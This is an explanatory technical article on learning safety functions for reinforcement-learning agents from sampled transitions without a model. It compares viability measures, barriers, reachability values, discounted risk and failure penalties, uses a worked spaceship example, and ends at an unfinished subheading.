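# Learning a safety measure from sampled transitions without a model, and what is guaranteed before it converges

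## Failure, viability and what it means to learn safety from samples

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, meaning any system that chooses actions, by letting it act and scoring the results. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks where some errors are serious, such as a drone crashing or a walking robot falling over, so it also involves identifying actions the agent must avoid. One way to do this is to learn a safety function, which scores states or actions by how safe they are, using only a record of the actions tried and where each one led.

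In *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019), Heim, von Rohr and colleagues proposed such a function for robots whose motion is hard to model. In their simulations, using the incomplete estimate already reduced failures. They acknowledged that a method that assumes nothing about the robot's dynamics (the rules by which its state changes) can guarantee safety only once the estimate has converged, meaning it equals the true safety function or stays within a stated error of it. How useful this is to a user depends on what counts as failure and what "guarantee" means.

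### States that are already lost

A state describes the agent's situation at one moment, such as the position of a self-driving car, and an action is one of the choices available in that state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains these standard terms at textbook length. A transition is a record of one step that contains the state, the action, the next state, and whether the system failed. In a deterministic system, the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state, s′ = T(s, a), where T is the transition map. In a random system, the state and action determine only the probability of each possible next state.

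The failure set contains the states that the system must never enter, such as a robot lying on the floor or a car that has hit the wall. Engineers can usually specify this set easily. Unviable states are harder to identify. In these states, the system has not yet failed, but no choice of actions can avoid failure. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that has stumbled too far to recover but has not yet landed. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) gives the example of a car moving too fast and too close to a forbidden area. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call such states "irrecoverable" and do not expect the engineer to list them, because that would require knowledge of the dynamics.

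The word "safe" is ambiguous. Eisele and colleagues call every state outside the failure set safe, even the state of the robot in mid-fall, and they acknowledge that other researchers use the word differently. Thomas and colleagues call that state unsafe. "Viable" and "unviable" avoid the ambiguity.

### A spaceship with four heights

Heim and colleagues explain their ideas with the example of a hovering spaceship, where gravity pulls harder as the ship nears the ground. The ship in the table below follows the same pattern. States 1 to 4 are heights, with 1 the highest, and state 5 is the crash. Each entry gives the next state.

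| State | Thrust off | Low thrust | High thrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The obvious safety rule, which forbids any action whose next state is 5, does not prevent every crash. It forbids four of the twelve state-action pairs in the table and permits the other eight, including low thrust at height 3, which takes the ship to height 4. Every action there leads to state 5, so the rule forbids them all and the ship crashes whatever it does. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) describes the general problem that a controller which merely stays out of the failure set at each step may reach a point where it can no longer do so.

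Looking two steps ahead would save this ship, but a heavier one with weaker engines might need to look ten ahead. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) point out in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* that nobody knows in advance how long the prediction has to be. Thomas and colleagues get around this by assuming that, from any irrecoverable state, every sequence of actions reaches a failure within some fixed number of steps. Even then, looking ahead requires some way of predicting where untried actions lead.

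Viability theory is the mathematics of keeping a system within limits over its whole future. Its central object is the viability kernel, the set of all states from which some choice of actions avoids failure forever. Heim and colleagues define it as the largest set of non-failed states in which every state has an action that keeps the system inside the set. The definition specifies the largest set because smaller sets can have the same property. For example, {1} has it because low thrust keeps the ship at height 1, and {3} has it because high thrust keeps the ship at height 3.

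When the transition map is known, a trimming procedure finds the largest such set. The procedure in *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (Heim and Spröwitz, 2018) starts with all the state-action pairs that do not fail immediately, drops every pair whose next state has no pair left, and repeats this step until nothing changes. For the spaceship, the starting list is the eight pairs that the one-step rule permits. None of them belongs to state 4, since every action there crashes the ship. The first pass therefore drops low thrust in state 3, which leads to state 4. Seven pairs remain, and states 1, 2 and 3 each still have at least one, so the second pass drops nothing. The viability kernel is {1, 2, 3}. State 4 is unviable because it is outside the kernel but is not itself a crash.

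The seven surviving pairs form the viable set, which consists of all state-action pairs that lead into the viability kernel. It contains every action at heights 1 and 2, but only high thrust at height 3. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe note that a system that starts in the kernel avoids failure if and only if it always chooses from the viable set. An agent that has this set can look up its next action instead of predicting.

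Height 3 is viable, but only one action in three keeps the ship alive there. The safety measure of Heim and colleagues captures this by scoring a state by the quantity of viable actions it has. The ship also can never climb back from height 3 to heights 1 and 2, and some researchers require more than viability for that reason. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes an earlier algorithm that had to guarantee a way back to the initial safe state. For a ship starting at height 1, that requirement would rule out switching the engine off at height 2, even though the ship could then hover at height 3 forever.

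When transitions are random, papers define the viability kernel differently. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) keeps the strict definition, in which the kernel contains the states from which the system can avoid failure "almost surely", meaning with probability one. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts a state in the kernel if policies can make the probability of ever violating safety zero or arbitrarily close to zero. The two definitions agree whenever some policy minimizes this probability. Eisele and colleagues use a looser condition, under which a state is viable if some policy avoids failure for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small tolerance. They do so because their systems have unbounded noise, which rules out any statement about an infinite future.

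Suppose high thrust at height 3 misfires once in a thousand firings and drops the ship to the ground. Under the strict definition, the kernel shrinks to {1, 2}, because a ship that hovers at height 3 long enough will crash. With a 5% tolerance for failure, height 3 is still viable over 10 steps, because the ship has about a 99% chance of surviving. Over 100 steps that chance falls to about 90%, so height 3 is no longer viable.

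### With a model and without one

The trimming procedure needs the entire table, which makes it model-based. A model-based method works out consequences from a transition map that it is given or fits from data. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) makes the usual distinction that model-based methods learn a model of the environment and derive behaviour from it, while model-free methods learn directly from experience without explicitly modelling the environment.

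A model-free safety learner needs much less to begin with. It must be able to try an action, observe the next state, and receive a signal when the system fails. In the problem that Heim and colleagues pose, the learner does not know beforehand which states are failures. But a single transition reveals little. If a ship tries low thrust at height 3, the learner records "next state 4, no failure". From that record, the action looks as safe as low thrust at height 2, which is harmless and gives "next state 2, no failure". The learner can discover the difference only after later crashes from height 4.

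A method that learns from data can still be model-based. Eisele and colleagues start with some recorded experience and no equations of motion, but they fit a predictor of the next state and train their safety rule on steps simulated with it. Model-free methods can also rely on assumptions. Heim and colleagues estimate their safety function with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a mean and an uncertainty at every point. They assume that nearby actions have similar safety values, which can be wrong.

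A model makes it possible to rule out an action before anyone has tried it. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) observe in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* that model-based methods can impose constraints that hold with probability one, whereas model-free methods mostly offer constraints that hold in expectation or with high probability. But the stronger guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If the table wrongly listed state 3 as the result of low thrust at height 3, the trimming procedure would certify an action that dooms the ship.

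### Five meanings of "guaranteed"

Researchers use "guarantee" for statements of very different strength, and papers with similar titles can be making quite different ones.

| Meaning | Exact statement | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| No failure ever | The probability of entering the failure set at any time is zero | No failures, so long as the assumptions hold |
| No failure with high probability | Over a stated period, the chance of one or more failures is at most δ | A failure in a fraction δ of such periods |
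| Bounded failure rate | The average number of failures, or the average cost, per run stays below a limit | Failures that continue forever at that rate |
| Finite expected total of unsafe actions | The expected number of unsafe choices, over all time, stays below a fixed number | Unsafe choices at any moment, including the first |
| Correctness only in the limit | The estimate approaches the true safety function as the number of samples grows without end | Any number of failures before then |

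Each statement must also specify the period it covers. Eisele and colleagues aim for training-time safety, meaning few failures while the agent is still learning, rather than safety after deployment. A guarantee for the finished policy may not cover any of the training. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of a large family of constrained learning algorithms, which ensure safety only at convergence and may violate their constraints before then.

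Most people would take "safe" to mean that failure never happens. Wachi and colleagues list a formal counterpart, a constraint that must hold with probability one at every time step, and report that researchers who adopt it have extremely safety-critical applications in mind, such as planetary exploration and medical treatment.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) states that high-probability and bounded-rate safety constraints are not equivalent. The first kind limits the chance that a run contains any unsafe step, while the second limits the expected number of unsafe steps. One robot might press against a wall for 50 steps in one run out of 100, and another might brush the wall for a single step in every second run. Both average half an unsafe step per run, but the first has a 1% chance of touching the wall in a given run and the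 second has a 50% chance. Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, so limiting the expected number to 0.01 also limits the probability to 1%.

If a failure ends the run, as a crash does, each run contains at most one failure, so the expected number of failures in a run equals the probability of failing. The distinction between high-probability safety and a bounded failure rate then disappears for a single run, but it matters again over the length of training. A 1% chance of crashing sounds like high-probability safety for one run, but it is a bounded failure rate for the training period as a whole. Over 1,000 independent runs, it produces ten crashes on average, and the chance of completing all of them without a crash is about 1 in 23,000.

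Some results combine a limit on expected cost with a high-probability guarantee. Vignola and colleagues limit the expected cost in each training episode and prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the limit holds in all episodes at once. This probability is over the randomness in the learning process. The limit applies to the average cost, so a single run can still exceed it, as they note.

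A finite bound on expected exposure is a different kind of guarantee. Castellano and colleagues define exposure as the number of times a learner takes a truly unsafe action, whether or not harm follows. Their simplest case is a row of slot machines, some of which cause damage with an unknown probability μ. The learner discards a machine the first time it causes damage. A machine with damage probability μ lasts 1/μ pulls on average, so expected exposure is at most the sum of 1/μ over the unsafe machines, however long the learner plays. For three machines with damage probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, the bound is 2 + 10 + 100 = 112 unsafe pulls, although the machines can cause damage only three times. Most of the bound comes from the machine least likely to cause damage. Castellano and colleagues accept that a model-free learner cannot avoid unsafe events in training, and aim to limit how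 many there are.

A similar count applies to the spaceship if the learner never repeats an action it knows to be unsafe, and treats an action as unsafe once every action at the next height has led to a crash. The learner may crash once by switching the engine off at height 3. It may crash up to three more times at height 4, once for each thrust setting, and may choose low thrust at height 3 three times to get there. That makes at most four crashes and seven unsafe choices, after which it makes no more. A bound on the failure rate does not limit the total in this way, because even one crash in every hundred runs adds up without limit.

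Correctness only in the limit is the weakest of the five guarantees, and it is what Heim and colleagues prove. For a system with finitely many states and actions, they show that under infinite random sampling the estimate for every unviable or failing state-action pair converges to its correct value, zero. The theorem doesn't limit the number of samples or crashes along the way, and its sampling condition even requires crashes. A learner that drew the spaceship's twelve pairs with equal probability would pick one outside the viable set in five draws out of twelve on average, even after the estimate was right.

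## Choosing which safety function to learn

A learner without the spaceship's full table needs a safety function it can correct after each transition. Such a function must have a recursion, an equation that links the score of a state-action pair to the scores at the next state. After each transition, the learner moves its stored score toward the value the equation gives. At least five safety functions have such recursions. They require different signals from the system, and a score of 0.5 means something different in each.

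They also share a difficulty, because a recursion for safety can have several solutions, only one of which is right. Suppose someone marked every action of the spaceship as doomed. An action is doomed if it leads only to doomed actions, so the marks would be consistent with one another, and no transition could contradict them. Some learners handle this with an optimistic start, in which the initial scores rate every pair at least as safe as it is. Others use discounting, which multiplies the influence of the future by a factor γ, slightly below 1, at each step. Discounting makes the solution unique, but it also changes the scores.

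### Counting viable actions

Heim and colleagues write their safety measure, the count of viable actions at a state s, as Λ(s). When actions vary continuously, it is the length, area or volume of the viable range. The state-action form Λ_Q(s, a) is the measure of the next state, so it counts the viable actions the system will have after the move. The spaceship has these scores:

| State | Λ | Λ_Q, thrust off | Λ_Q, low thrust | Λ_Q, high thrust |
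|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A pair is viable exactly when its Λ_Q is above zero, and Λ for a state is the number of positive entries in its row. This gives the recursion:

Λ_Q(s, a) = the number of actions a′ with Λ_Q(s′, a′) > 0, or 0 if s′ is a failure.

The only signals it needs are the next state and whether the system failed.

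A user who wants room for error can require more than viability. Heim and colleagues define a safe level set as all pairs with Λ_Q above a chosen level λ. For the spaceship, λ = 0 gives the seven viable pairs. Raising λ to 2 removes two of them, switching the engine off at height 2 and hovering at height 3, so the ship stays where all three thrust settings are viable.

Heim and colleagues state that a system can maintain any such level indefinitely, but this is not true in general. It holds for λ = 0, by the definition of the viability kernel, and for this ship at λ = 2. The measure counts all actions that avoid failure, including any that lead to a state with a lower score. Suppose every thrust setting at height 2 let the ship sink to height 3. Height 2 would still score 3, because the ship could hover at height 3 afterwards, but the next state would score only 1.

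The count also depends on how the engineer lists the actions. Splitting high thrust into ten nearly identical settings would raise the count for height 3 from 1 to 10 without making the ship safer. Heim and colleagues define the measure only for deterministic systems, so it can't express the probability of failure.

### A barrier with two values

The barrier function of Castellano and colleagues drops the count and keeps only the verdict. It uses a damage signal D, which is 1 if a transition causes damage and 0 otherwise. The logarithm of 1 − D is then 0 for a harmless step and minus infinity for a damaging one, and the recursion is

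B(s, a) = average of [ log(1 − D) + the largest B(s′, a′) over actions a′ ].

The learner starts by giving every state-action pair a score of 0. A pair's score drops to minus infinity when the pair causes damage or leads to a state where every action already scores minus infinity. On the deterministic spaceship, the seven viable pairs stay at 0 and the other five fall to minus infinity.

Unlike the measure, the barrier also applies to random systems, but it is very strict there. Suppose again that high thrust at height 3 misfires once in a thousand firings. Hovering there then scores minus infinity, the same as switching the engine off, although the hovering ship would last a thousand steps on average and the other would crash at once. If every action a robot takes carries some tiny chance of damage, the true barrier is minus infinity everywhere and can't be used to rank actions. Castellano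 and colleagues offer a looser version that allows up to M damaging events per run, which they reduce to the strict version by enlarging the state.

Once a value reaches minus infinity, the update can never raise it again. This is appropriate when the damage signal is reliable, because one damaging event proves that an action is not perfectly safe. But if the sensor is faulty, a single false alarm would permanently rule out a good action.

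Castellano and colleagues also prove that, for bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1, the value of a policy under the safety constraint is the sum of an ordinary task value and a barrier term. An agent can therefore learn the barrier without any reward, and reuse it if the task changes but the dynamics and the definition of damage stay the same.

### The worst margin still to come

A failure signal gives no warning as a car approaches a wall, whereas a distance sensor does. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, can use that extra information. The engineer supplies a margin g(s) that is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value V(s) is the worst margin that the system will meet in its whole future if it acts as well as possible:

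V(s) = min{ g(s), the largest V(s′) over actions }.

If V is 0.4 metres, the car can stay at least that far from every obstacle forever. If V is negative, a collision is unavoidable.

This is more informative than a count or a verdict, but someone has to design the margin. Heim and colleagues object that such hand-made functions usually only indicate what might cause failure, such as the temperature of an engine or the slope of the ground under a rover. If the system reports only failure, the engineer can set g to +1 before a failure and −1 after it. V then takes only those two values and carries no more information than the barrier.

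Control engineers traditionally solve this equation on a grid of states, using a known model. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) report in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* that this has worked in practice for at most six state dimensions. Learning from samples would avoid the grid, but the equation has no unique solution, since any constant below the lowest margin satisfies it.

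In 2019 Fisac and colleagues proposed a discounted version, which Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, and other later papers build on. Without disturbances, it reads

V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), the largest V(s′) over actions }.

One can read γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ it ends now, and only the present margin counts. The equation is a contraction, meaning that applying it once to any two guesses reduces the largest gap between them to at most γ times its previous size. Applying it repeatedly leads to the same solution from any starting guess. This made the equation usable with Q-learning, the standard model-free method, which stores a score for each state-action pair and corrects it after every transition. Ganai and colleagues list the 2019 work as model-free, with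 results on deterministic systems of up to 18 dimensions.

The discounted solution can have the wrong sign, though. If a system's margin is +1 until it crashes and −1 afterwards, and it is certain to crash in n steps, its true worst margin is −1, but the discounted equation gives 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, this is positive when the crash is 69 or more steps away. For a crash 200 steps away, it is 0.73, close to the value of 1 for a system that never crashes.

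The error is always in this direction because the discounted score is never below the true worst margin. Viable states therefore keep their non-negative scores, but some doomed states also get non-negative scores. Raising γ toward 1 removes the error but slows learning, so practitioners often raise it gradually during training. The contraction halves an error in 69 rounds of updates at γ = 0.99 and in 693 at γ = 0.999. In this example, those numbers are also how many steps before failure the sign becomes wrong, so detecting failure ten times as far ahead takes ten times as many rounds.

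Random transitions cause a separate problem because the version Rao and colleagues use averages over possible next states, in addition to assuming a worst-case disturbance. If an action leads to a crash (−1) with probability 10% and to permanent safety (+1) otherwise, the average is 0.8, so a user who checks only the sign would approve the action.

### The discounted risk of failure

When the system reports only failures and the user can tolerate some risk, a natural choice is to estimate the probability of failing. Massiani and colleagues define a discounted risk ρ. For a deterministic system it equals γⁿ if the system fails after n steps, and 0 if it never fails. As a recursion over state-action pairs, it is

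ρ(s, a) = γ × average of [ 1 if s′ is a failure, otherwise the smallest ρ(s′, a′) over actions a′ ].

Discounting makes the result smaller the further away a failure is, so it is not a probability of failure. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the user permits any action with a risk below 0.2. A system that is certain to fail in 200 steps scores 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, so its actions are permitted until it is 160 steps from failure. The score then crosses the threshold, but no action can prevent the failure because the system was unviable from the start.

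With a larger γ, the check detects failures further ahead, but it still misses those that are far enough away. With γ = 0.999, certain failure in 200 steps scores 0.82 and fails the check, but certain failure in 2,000 steps scores about 0.14 and passes. The right γ depends on how long the system can take to fail after its last chance to recover, which a model-free learner doesn't know beforehand.

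The score also combines how likely a crash is with how soon it would happen, which a user would want to know separately. An action with a 13.5% chance of an immediate crash and no danger afterwards also scores 0.13, even though that system will probably be fine and the earlier system will certainly be destroyed.

In a deterministic system, a threshold of exactly zero avoids this distortion. Massiani and colleagues show that a policy is safe from a given state if and only if its discounted risk there is zero. But a neural network's estimate will rarely be exactly zero, so using one requires a positive threshold, which reintroduces the distortion.

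Discounting distorts the comparison between states, but removing the discount can make comparison impossible when failures are random. If the spaceship's engine can misfire at every height, every ship eventually crashes, so the undiscounted risk is 1 for all of them. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about earlier work on safety probabilities, noting that over an infinite future the probability of staying safe is typically zero everywhere unless the system can be made safe with probability one.

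### A failure penalty inside the task

Many engineers don't learn a separate safety function at all. They subtract a penalty p from the reward when the system fails, and let the agent learn an ordinary task value function:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the largest Q(s′, a′) over actions a′, except that −p replaces the largest Q if s′ is a failure.

Adding a penalty for failure to the reward needs only the reward and the failure signal, and it works with standard reinforcement learning software. The usual worry is that the size of the penalty is a guess. The agent may still crash for the sake of reward if the penalty is too small, and may be needlessly cautious if it is too large.

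Massiani and colleagues prove that the second worry is unfounded for optimal policies, under two assumptions: the system is deterministic, and there is an upper limit T on how long it can take to fail once it is unviable. A finite threshold p* then exists. For any penalty above it, every optimal policy avoids failure from every viable state, and also earns as much reward as any safe policy can. They call the resulting function a safe value function. In discrete time, their threshold is

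p* = [ R_U (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in) / γ − V_min ] / γ^T.

Here R_U is the highest reward per step in an unviable state, R_out is the highest reward for any pair outside the viable set, and R_in is the lowest reward for any pair inside it. V_min is the lowest value of any viable state under the best safe policy. The first term is the most reward the agent could collect on its way to failure. Dividing by γ^T offsets the discount on a penalty that arrives T steps later.

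Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and, in the worst case, doomed states earn 1 per step while viable ones earn nothing. The spaceship crashes one step after it becomes unviable, so with γ = 0.99 any penalty above about 3 is enough. If failure could take 200 steps, the threshold would be about 655 with γ = 0.99 and about 16 billion with γ = 0.9. Massiani and colleagues warn that agents with a low γ can need extremely large penalties, which may cause poor exploration or numerical trouble. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best, though it is often impossible to compute.

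Assuming a limit T rules out many smooth models of motion, in which a state just outside the viability kernel can take arbitrarily long to fail, and takes longer the closer it is to the edge. Massiani and colleagues respond that physical systems often don't behave this way.

Their theorem also covers only zero risk. A penalty is unsuitable for someone who wants a particular non-zero level of risk, as their counterexample shows. In it, a user accepts a discounted risk of 0.01, and the best policy takes a rewarding but fatal action 10% of the time. The penalized agent always takes that action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability of taking it is equally good, so the agent has no reason to choose 10%.

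The viability kernel can be recovered from a safe value function, since some cut-off separates the values of viable states from those of unviable ones. But finding the cut-off requires the same kind of knowledge as finding p*, and each new task requires a new value function.

Rao and colleagues combine task and safety differently, by using a safety score to cap the future task value in the recursion. Their agent learns both the task value and the safety score, which is the discounted worst margin of its current policy. The agent gains nothing from reward that would raise that value above the cap. Because the margin is in metres and the task value is a total of rewards, Rao and colleagues scale the margin to make the two comparable.

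They prove that the combined recursion is a contraction while the safety score is held fixed. During training, each policy change also changes the safety score, sometimes abruptly, so they update the safety score on a faster timescale than the task value. They prove convergence for systems with finitely many states and actions, and report near-zero violations at test time with neural networks on simulated control tasks. The theoretical safety result applies after convergence. Because the safety score still uses the 2019 equation, it can still miss a distant failure when γ is below 1.

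### Reducing the distortion

Several recent papers change the recursion so that it can be learned without such large errors. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, discount the future margin itself instead of blending it with the present one. Simplified to single steps, their recursion for avoiding failure is

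V(s) = min{ g(s), γ × the largest V(s′) over actions }.

Multiplying a margin by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so a state from which failure is unavoidable always has a negative value, however distant the failure. El-Hajj and colleagues prove that the recursion is a contraction and that its only solution equals the corresponding value function in Hamilton-Jacobi theory.

*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the undiscounted worst margin as its target and looks further ahead in each update. The learner draws a random number of steps n, with an average of 1/(1 − λ), and takes the worst margin it recorded over those steps. It includes its stored estimate for the state it has reached only with probability δⁿ. Chen and colleagues prove that the update is a contraction whenever δ is below 1, and that its solution approaches the true worst margin as λ approaches 1.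 δ therefore controls stability and λ controls accuracy, whereas γ controls both in the 2019 equation. With λ and δ both at 0.99, their formula gives a contraction factor of about 0.5 per update, compared with 0.99 for the one-step equation at γ = 0.99.

The example with margins of +1 and −1 allows a direct comparison. The scores below are the exact solutions with every parameter at 0.99, and positive means safe:

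| Situation | True worst margin | 2019 equation | El-Hajj and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash in 10 steps | −1 | −0.81 | −0.90 | −0.99 |
| Crash in 100 steps | −1 | 0.27 | −0.37 | −0.46 |
| Crash in 200 steps | −1 | 0.73 | −0.13 | 0.20 |
| Never crashes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The operator of El-Hajj and colleagues gets every sign right, but over an infinite future every viable state scores exactly 0, whatever its margin (how close the system will come to failure). In this example, the score is the discounted risk with a minus sign. The scores for a crash 200 steps away and for permanent safety differ by only 0.13, so a modest error in a neural network could hide the difference. The method of Chen and colleagues keeps the margin and moves the point at which the sign goes wrong from 69 steps to 167, but it doesn't remove the problem unless λ goes to 1.

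El-Hajj and colleagues tested two small systems, a mass that accelerates along a line and a car with constant speed and limited steering. The learned boundary for the car closely matched a reference solution. The test was not model-free, because the learner computed its targets from known dynamics. They also leave open whether training a network on the new recursion is guaranteed to converge.

Chen and colleagues tested their method on a simulated humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom. On flat ground, their score misclassified 0.21% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 49% for the 2019 equation. When the robot had to avoid moving obstacles, the rates were 6% and 60%. The discount explains little of this gap, because a variant of their method that removed the usual discount but looked only one step ahead still misclassified 47% on flat ground. Within the 2,000 updates of training, most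 of the gain came from propagating failures back over many steps at once.

On the physical robot, the advantage shrank. The error rates were 20% and 45% on flat ground, and 31% and 72% with obstacles. A shorter look-ahead did slightly better on flat ground, which Chen and colleagues attribute to noisy sensor data. Their method also evaluates only one fixed policy, so a state it rates as unsafe may still be viable under a better policy.

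Jang and colleagues address random systems in which no policy is perfectly safe. They start from the probability that a system following a given policy is still safe after t steps. For large t this probability is approximately

c × φ(s) × κᵗ,

where c is a constant. The number κ is the policy's long-run survival rate per step, and φ(s) compares starting states. If κ is 0.999, survival chances eventually fall by 0.1% per step from every starting state. A state with φ = 0.5 has half the long-run survival chance of a state with φ = 1. In mathematical terms, κ and φ are the dominant eigenvalue and eigenfunction of the operator that advances the survival probability by one step.

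To learn these quantities, the agent fits a score for state-action pairs so that the average score after a transition equals κ times the score before it, with failures scoring zero. It learns κ from the data, so nobody has to choose a discount factor. Jang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the pair κ and φ is unique up to scale. However, the training objective has other solutions, and the argument that training reaches the right one relies on an analogy with a classical algorithm and on experiments.

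One assumption is that the system can get from any safe state to any other before failing. Jang and colleagues expect this to hold for most real robots, but the spaceship violates it because it can't climb back from height 3. For example, a policy might hover at each of the first three heights, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of misfiring at height 3 only. Then κ is 1, because ships at heights 1 and 2 survive forever, and φ is 0 at height 3, the same score as at height 4, where the crash is immediate.

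Jang and colleagues report that their method balanced reward and safety better than three others in four simulated control tasks. They also used the safety score to choose actions for a robot arm pouring almonds into a pan, with training data that included 150 successful and 203 failed demonstrations. At each step the arm considered 50 candidate actions. In 20 trials per setting, picking the action with the tenth-highest score worked better than picking the one with the highest, because the highest scores tended to go to actions the data did not cover. The researchers warn that the score may be too optimistic while the policy is still changing.

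### Matching the function to the signal

The available signal narrows the choice. A learner that observes only whether the system has failed can't estimate its distance to failure. If the signal does give a margin, a function that records only whether a state is safe discards that extra information. The remaining choice depends on whether the system is random and whether the user accepts any risk.

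| Available signal and setting | Suitable function | Meaning of the score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure signal, deterministic system | Safety measure | Number of viable actions after the move | Depends on how the engineer lists the actions |
| Failure signal, no risk acceptable | Barrier | 0 if some policy avoids all damage, otherwise minus infinity | Treats a tiny risk like a certain crash |
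| Numerical margin in every state | Worst future margin | Closest approach to failure | Discounting can make a distant failure look safe |
| Failure signal, some risk acceptable | Discounted risk | A mixture of how likely and how soon failure is | A threshold can pass certain but distant failure |
| Failure signal, random system, no perfectly safe policy | Eigenfunction of the survival probability | Relative long-run chance of survival under one policy | Can fail when some moves are irreversible |
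| Reward and failure signal, one fixed task, no risk acceptable | Task value with a penalty | Total reward minus penalties | The required penalty grows quickly with the time to failure |

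## Learning the measure one transition at a time

For a system with finitely many states and actions, Heim and colleagues turn the recursion for Λ_Q into an update rule. The learner keeps a table with one estimate per state-action pair, and each time it tries a pair it overwrites that pair's entry:

Λ̂_Q(s, a) = 0 if the system failed, and Λ̂(s′) otherwise.

The hats mark estimates, and Λ̂(s′) is the number of entries for the next state that are currently positive. Only a failure gives the learner a value certain to be correct. After any other transition, the learner copies a number that depends on other entries in the table, which may still be wrong.

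### A table for the spaceship

Suppose the learner starts with a 3 in all twelve entries of the spaceship's table. This start is optimistic, since no height has more than three viable actions. All three entries at height 1 and the entries for low and high thrust at height 2 are already correct, and the other seven are too high. The ship begins at height 3, and the experimenter puts it back there after every crash.

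| Trial | Pair tried | Result | New entry | Λ̂(4) afterwards | Λ̂(3) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, low | Height 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4, off | Crash | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3, low | Height 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4, low | Crash | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 3, low | Height 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 4, high | Crash | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | 3, low | Height 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 4, any | Crash | 0 | 0 | 2 |
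| 9 | 3, off | Crash | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 3, high | Height 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Low thrust at height 3 still looks perfectly safe after its first trial, because the learner has not yet learned that height 4 is unviable. Each new crash there lowers the count for height 4, but the entry for low thrust at height 3 changes only when the learner tries that pair again. After trial 5 the entry is 1, which is also the correct score for hovering at height 3, so the learner can't yet tell the fatal action from the one that would save the ship. The entry reaches 0 on trial 7.

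One entry is still wrong after trial 10. Switching the engine off at height 2 scores 3 but should score 1. The ship can't climb, so the experimenter has to place it at height 2 for one last trial.

Learning the exact table requires at least four crashes. The learner can correct an entry only by trying that pair, and four pairs crash on every trial: switching the engine off at height 3, and all three thrust settings at height 4. The ship above crashed five times because the trial that finally set the entry for low thrust to 0 also moved the ship back to height 4. If an experimenter could place the ship at any height before each trial, seven trials in the right order would be enough, with four crashes. Drawing pairs uniformly at random takes about 54 trials on average, including about 18 crashes, because many trials come too early to correct anything.

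Starting even one entry too low can cause a permanent error. Suppose the entry for high thrust at height 3 wrongly starts at 0. If the ship tries that pair while the other two entries for height 3 are still positive, the learner changes the entry to 2, which corrects the error. If the learner first finds the other two actions unsafe and sets their entries to 0, height 3 has no positive entries left, and every later trial of high thrust produces another 0. The learner then permanently avoids a height where the ship could have hovered forever.

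### Sharing information between similar actions

The table doesn't generalize between pairs, so the number of crashes during learning grows with its size. With 100 thrust settings instead of three, there would be 100 crashes at height 4 alone. If height and thrust vary continuously, there are infinitely many pairs and the table is useless. Heim and colleagues replace it with a Gaussian process, which estimates the scores of all pairs from the samples collected so far.

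One crash can also lower the estimate for a neighbouring pair. Suppose the Gaussian process gives two nearby pairs a mean score of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. The ship tries one of them and crashes, so that pair's score is 0, which is 0.5 below its mean. Ignoring measurement noise, the mean for the untried pair falls by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, to 0.1. Its standard deviation falls to 0.2 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.12. The estimated probability that the untried pair is viable drops from above 99% to about 80%.

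The new standard deviation would have been 0.12 whatever score the ship had found. Bloor, Mowbray and colleagues (2026), in *Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Q-learning for Sample-Efficient Experimentation*, give the general formula, in which the variance depends on the samples' locations and assumed noise, but not on their values. The reported uncertainty therefore shrinks just as much after a wrong value as after a right one. This matters because most of the values the learner stores are its own estimates.

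A normal distribution also gives some probability to negative scores, though the measure can't be negative. Heim and colleagues treat all the probability below zero as the probability that the score is exactly zero, meaning that the pair is unviable. They acknowledge that with these probabilistic estimates, convergence to the true measure is no longer guaranteed.

### An optimistic set and a cautious set

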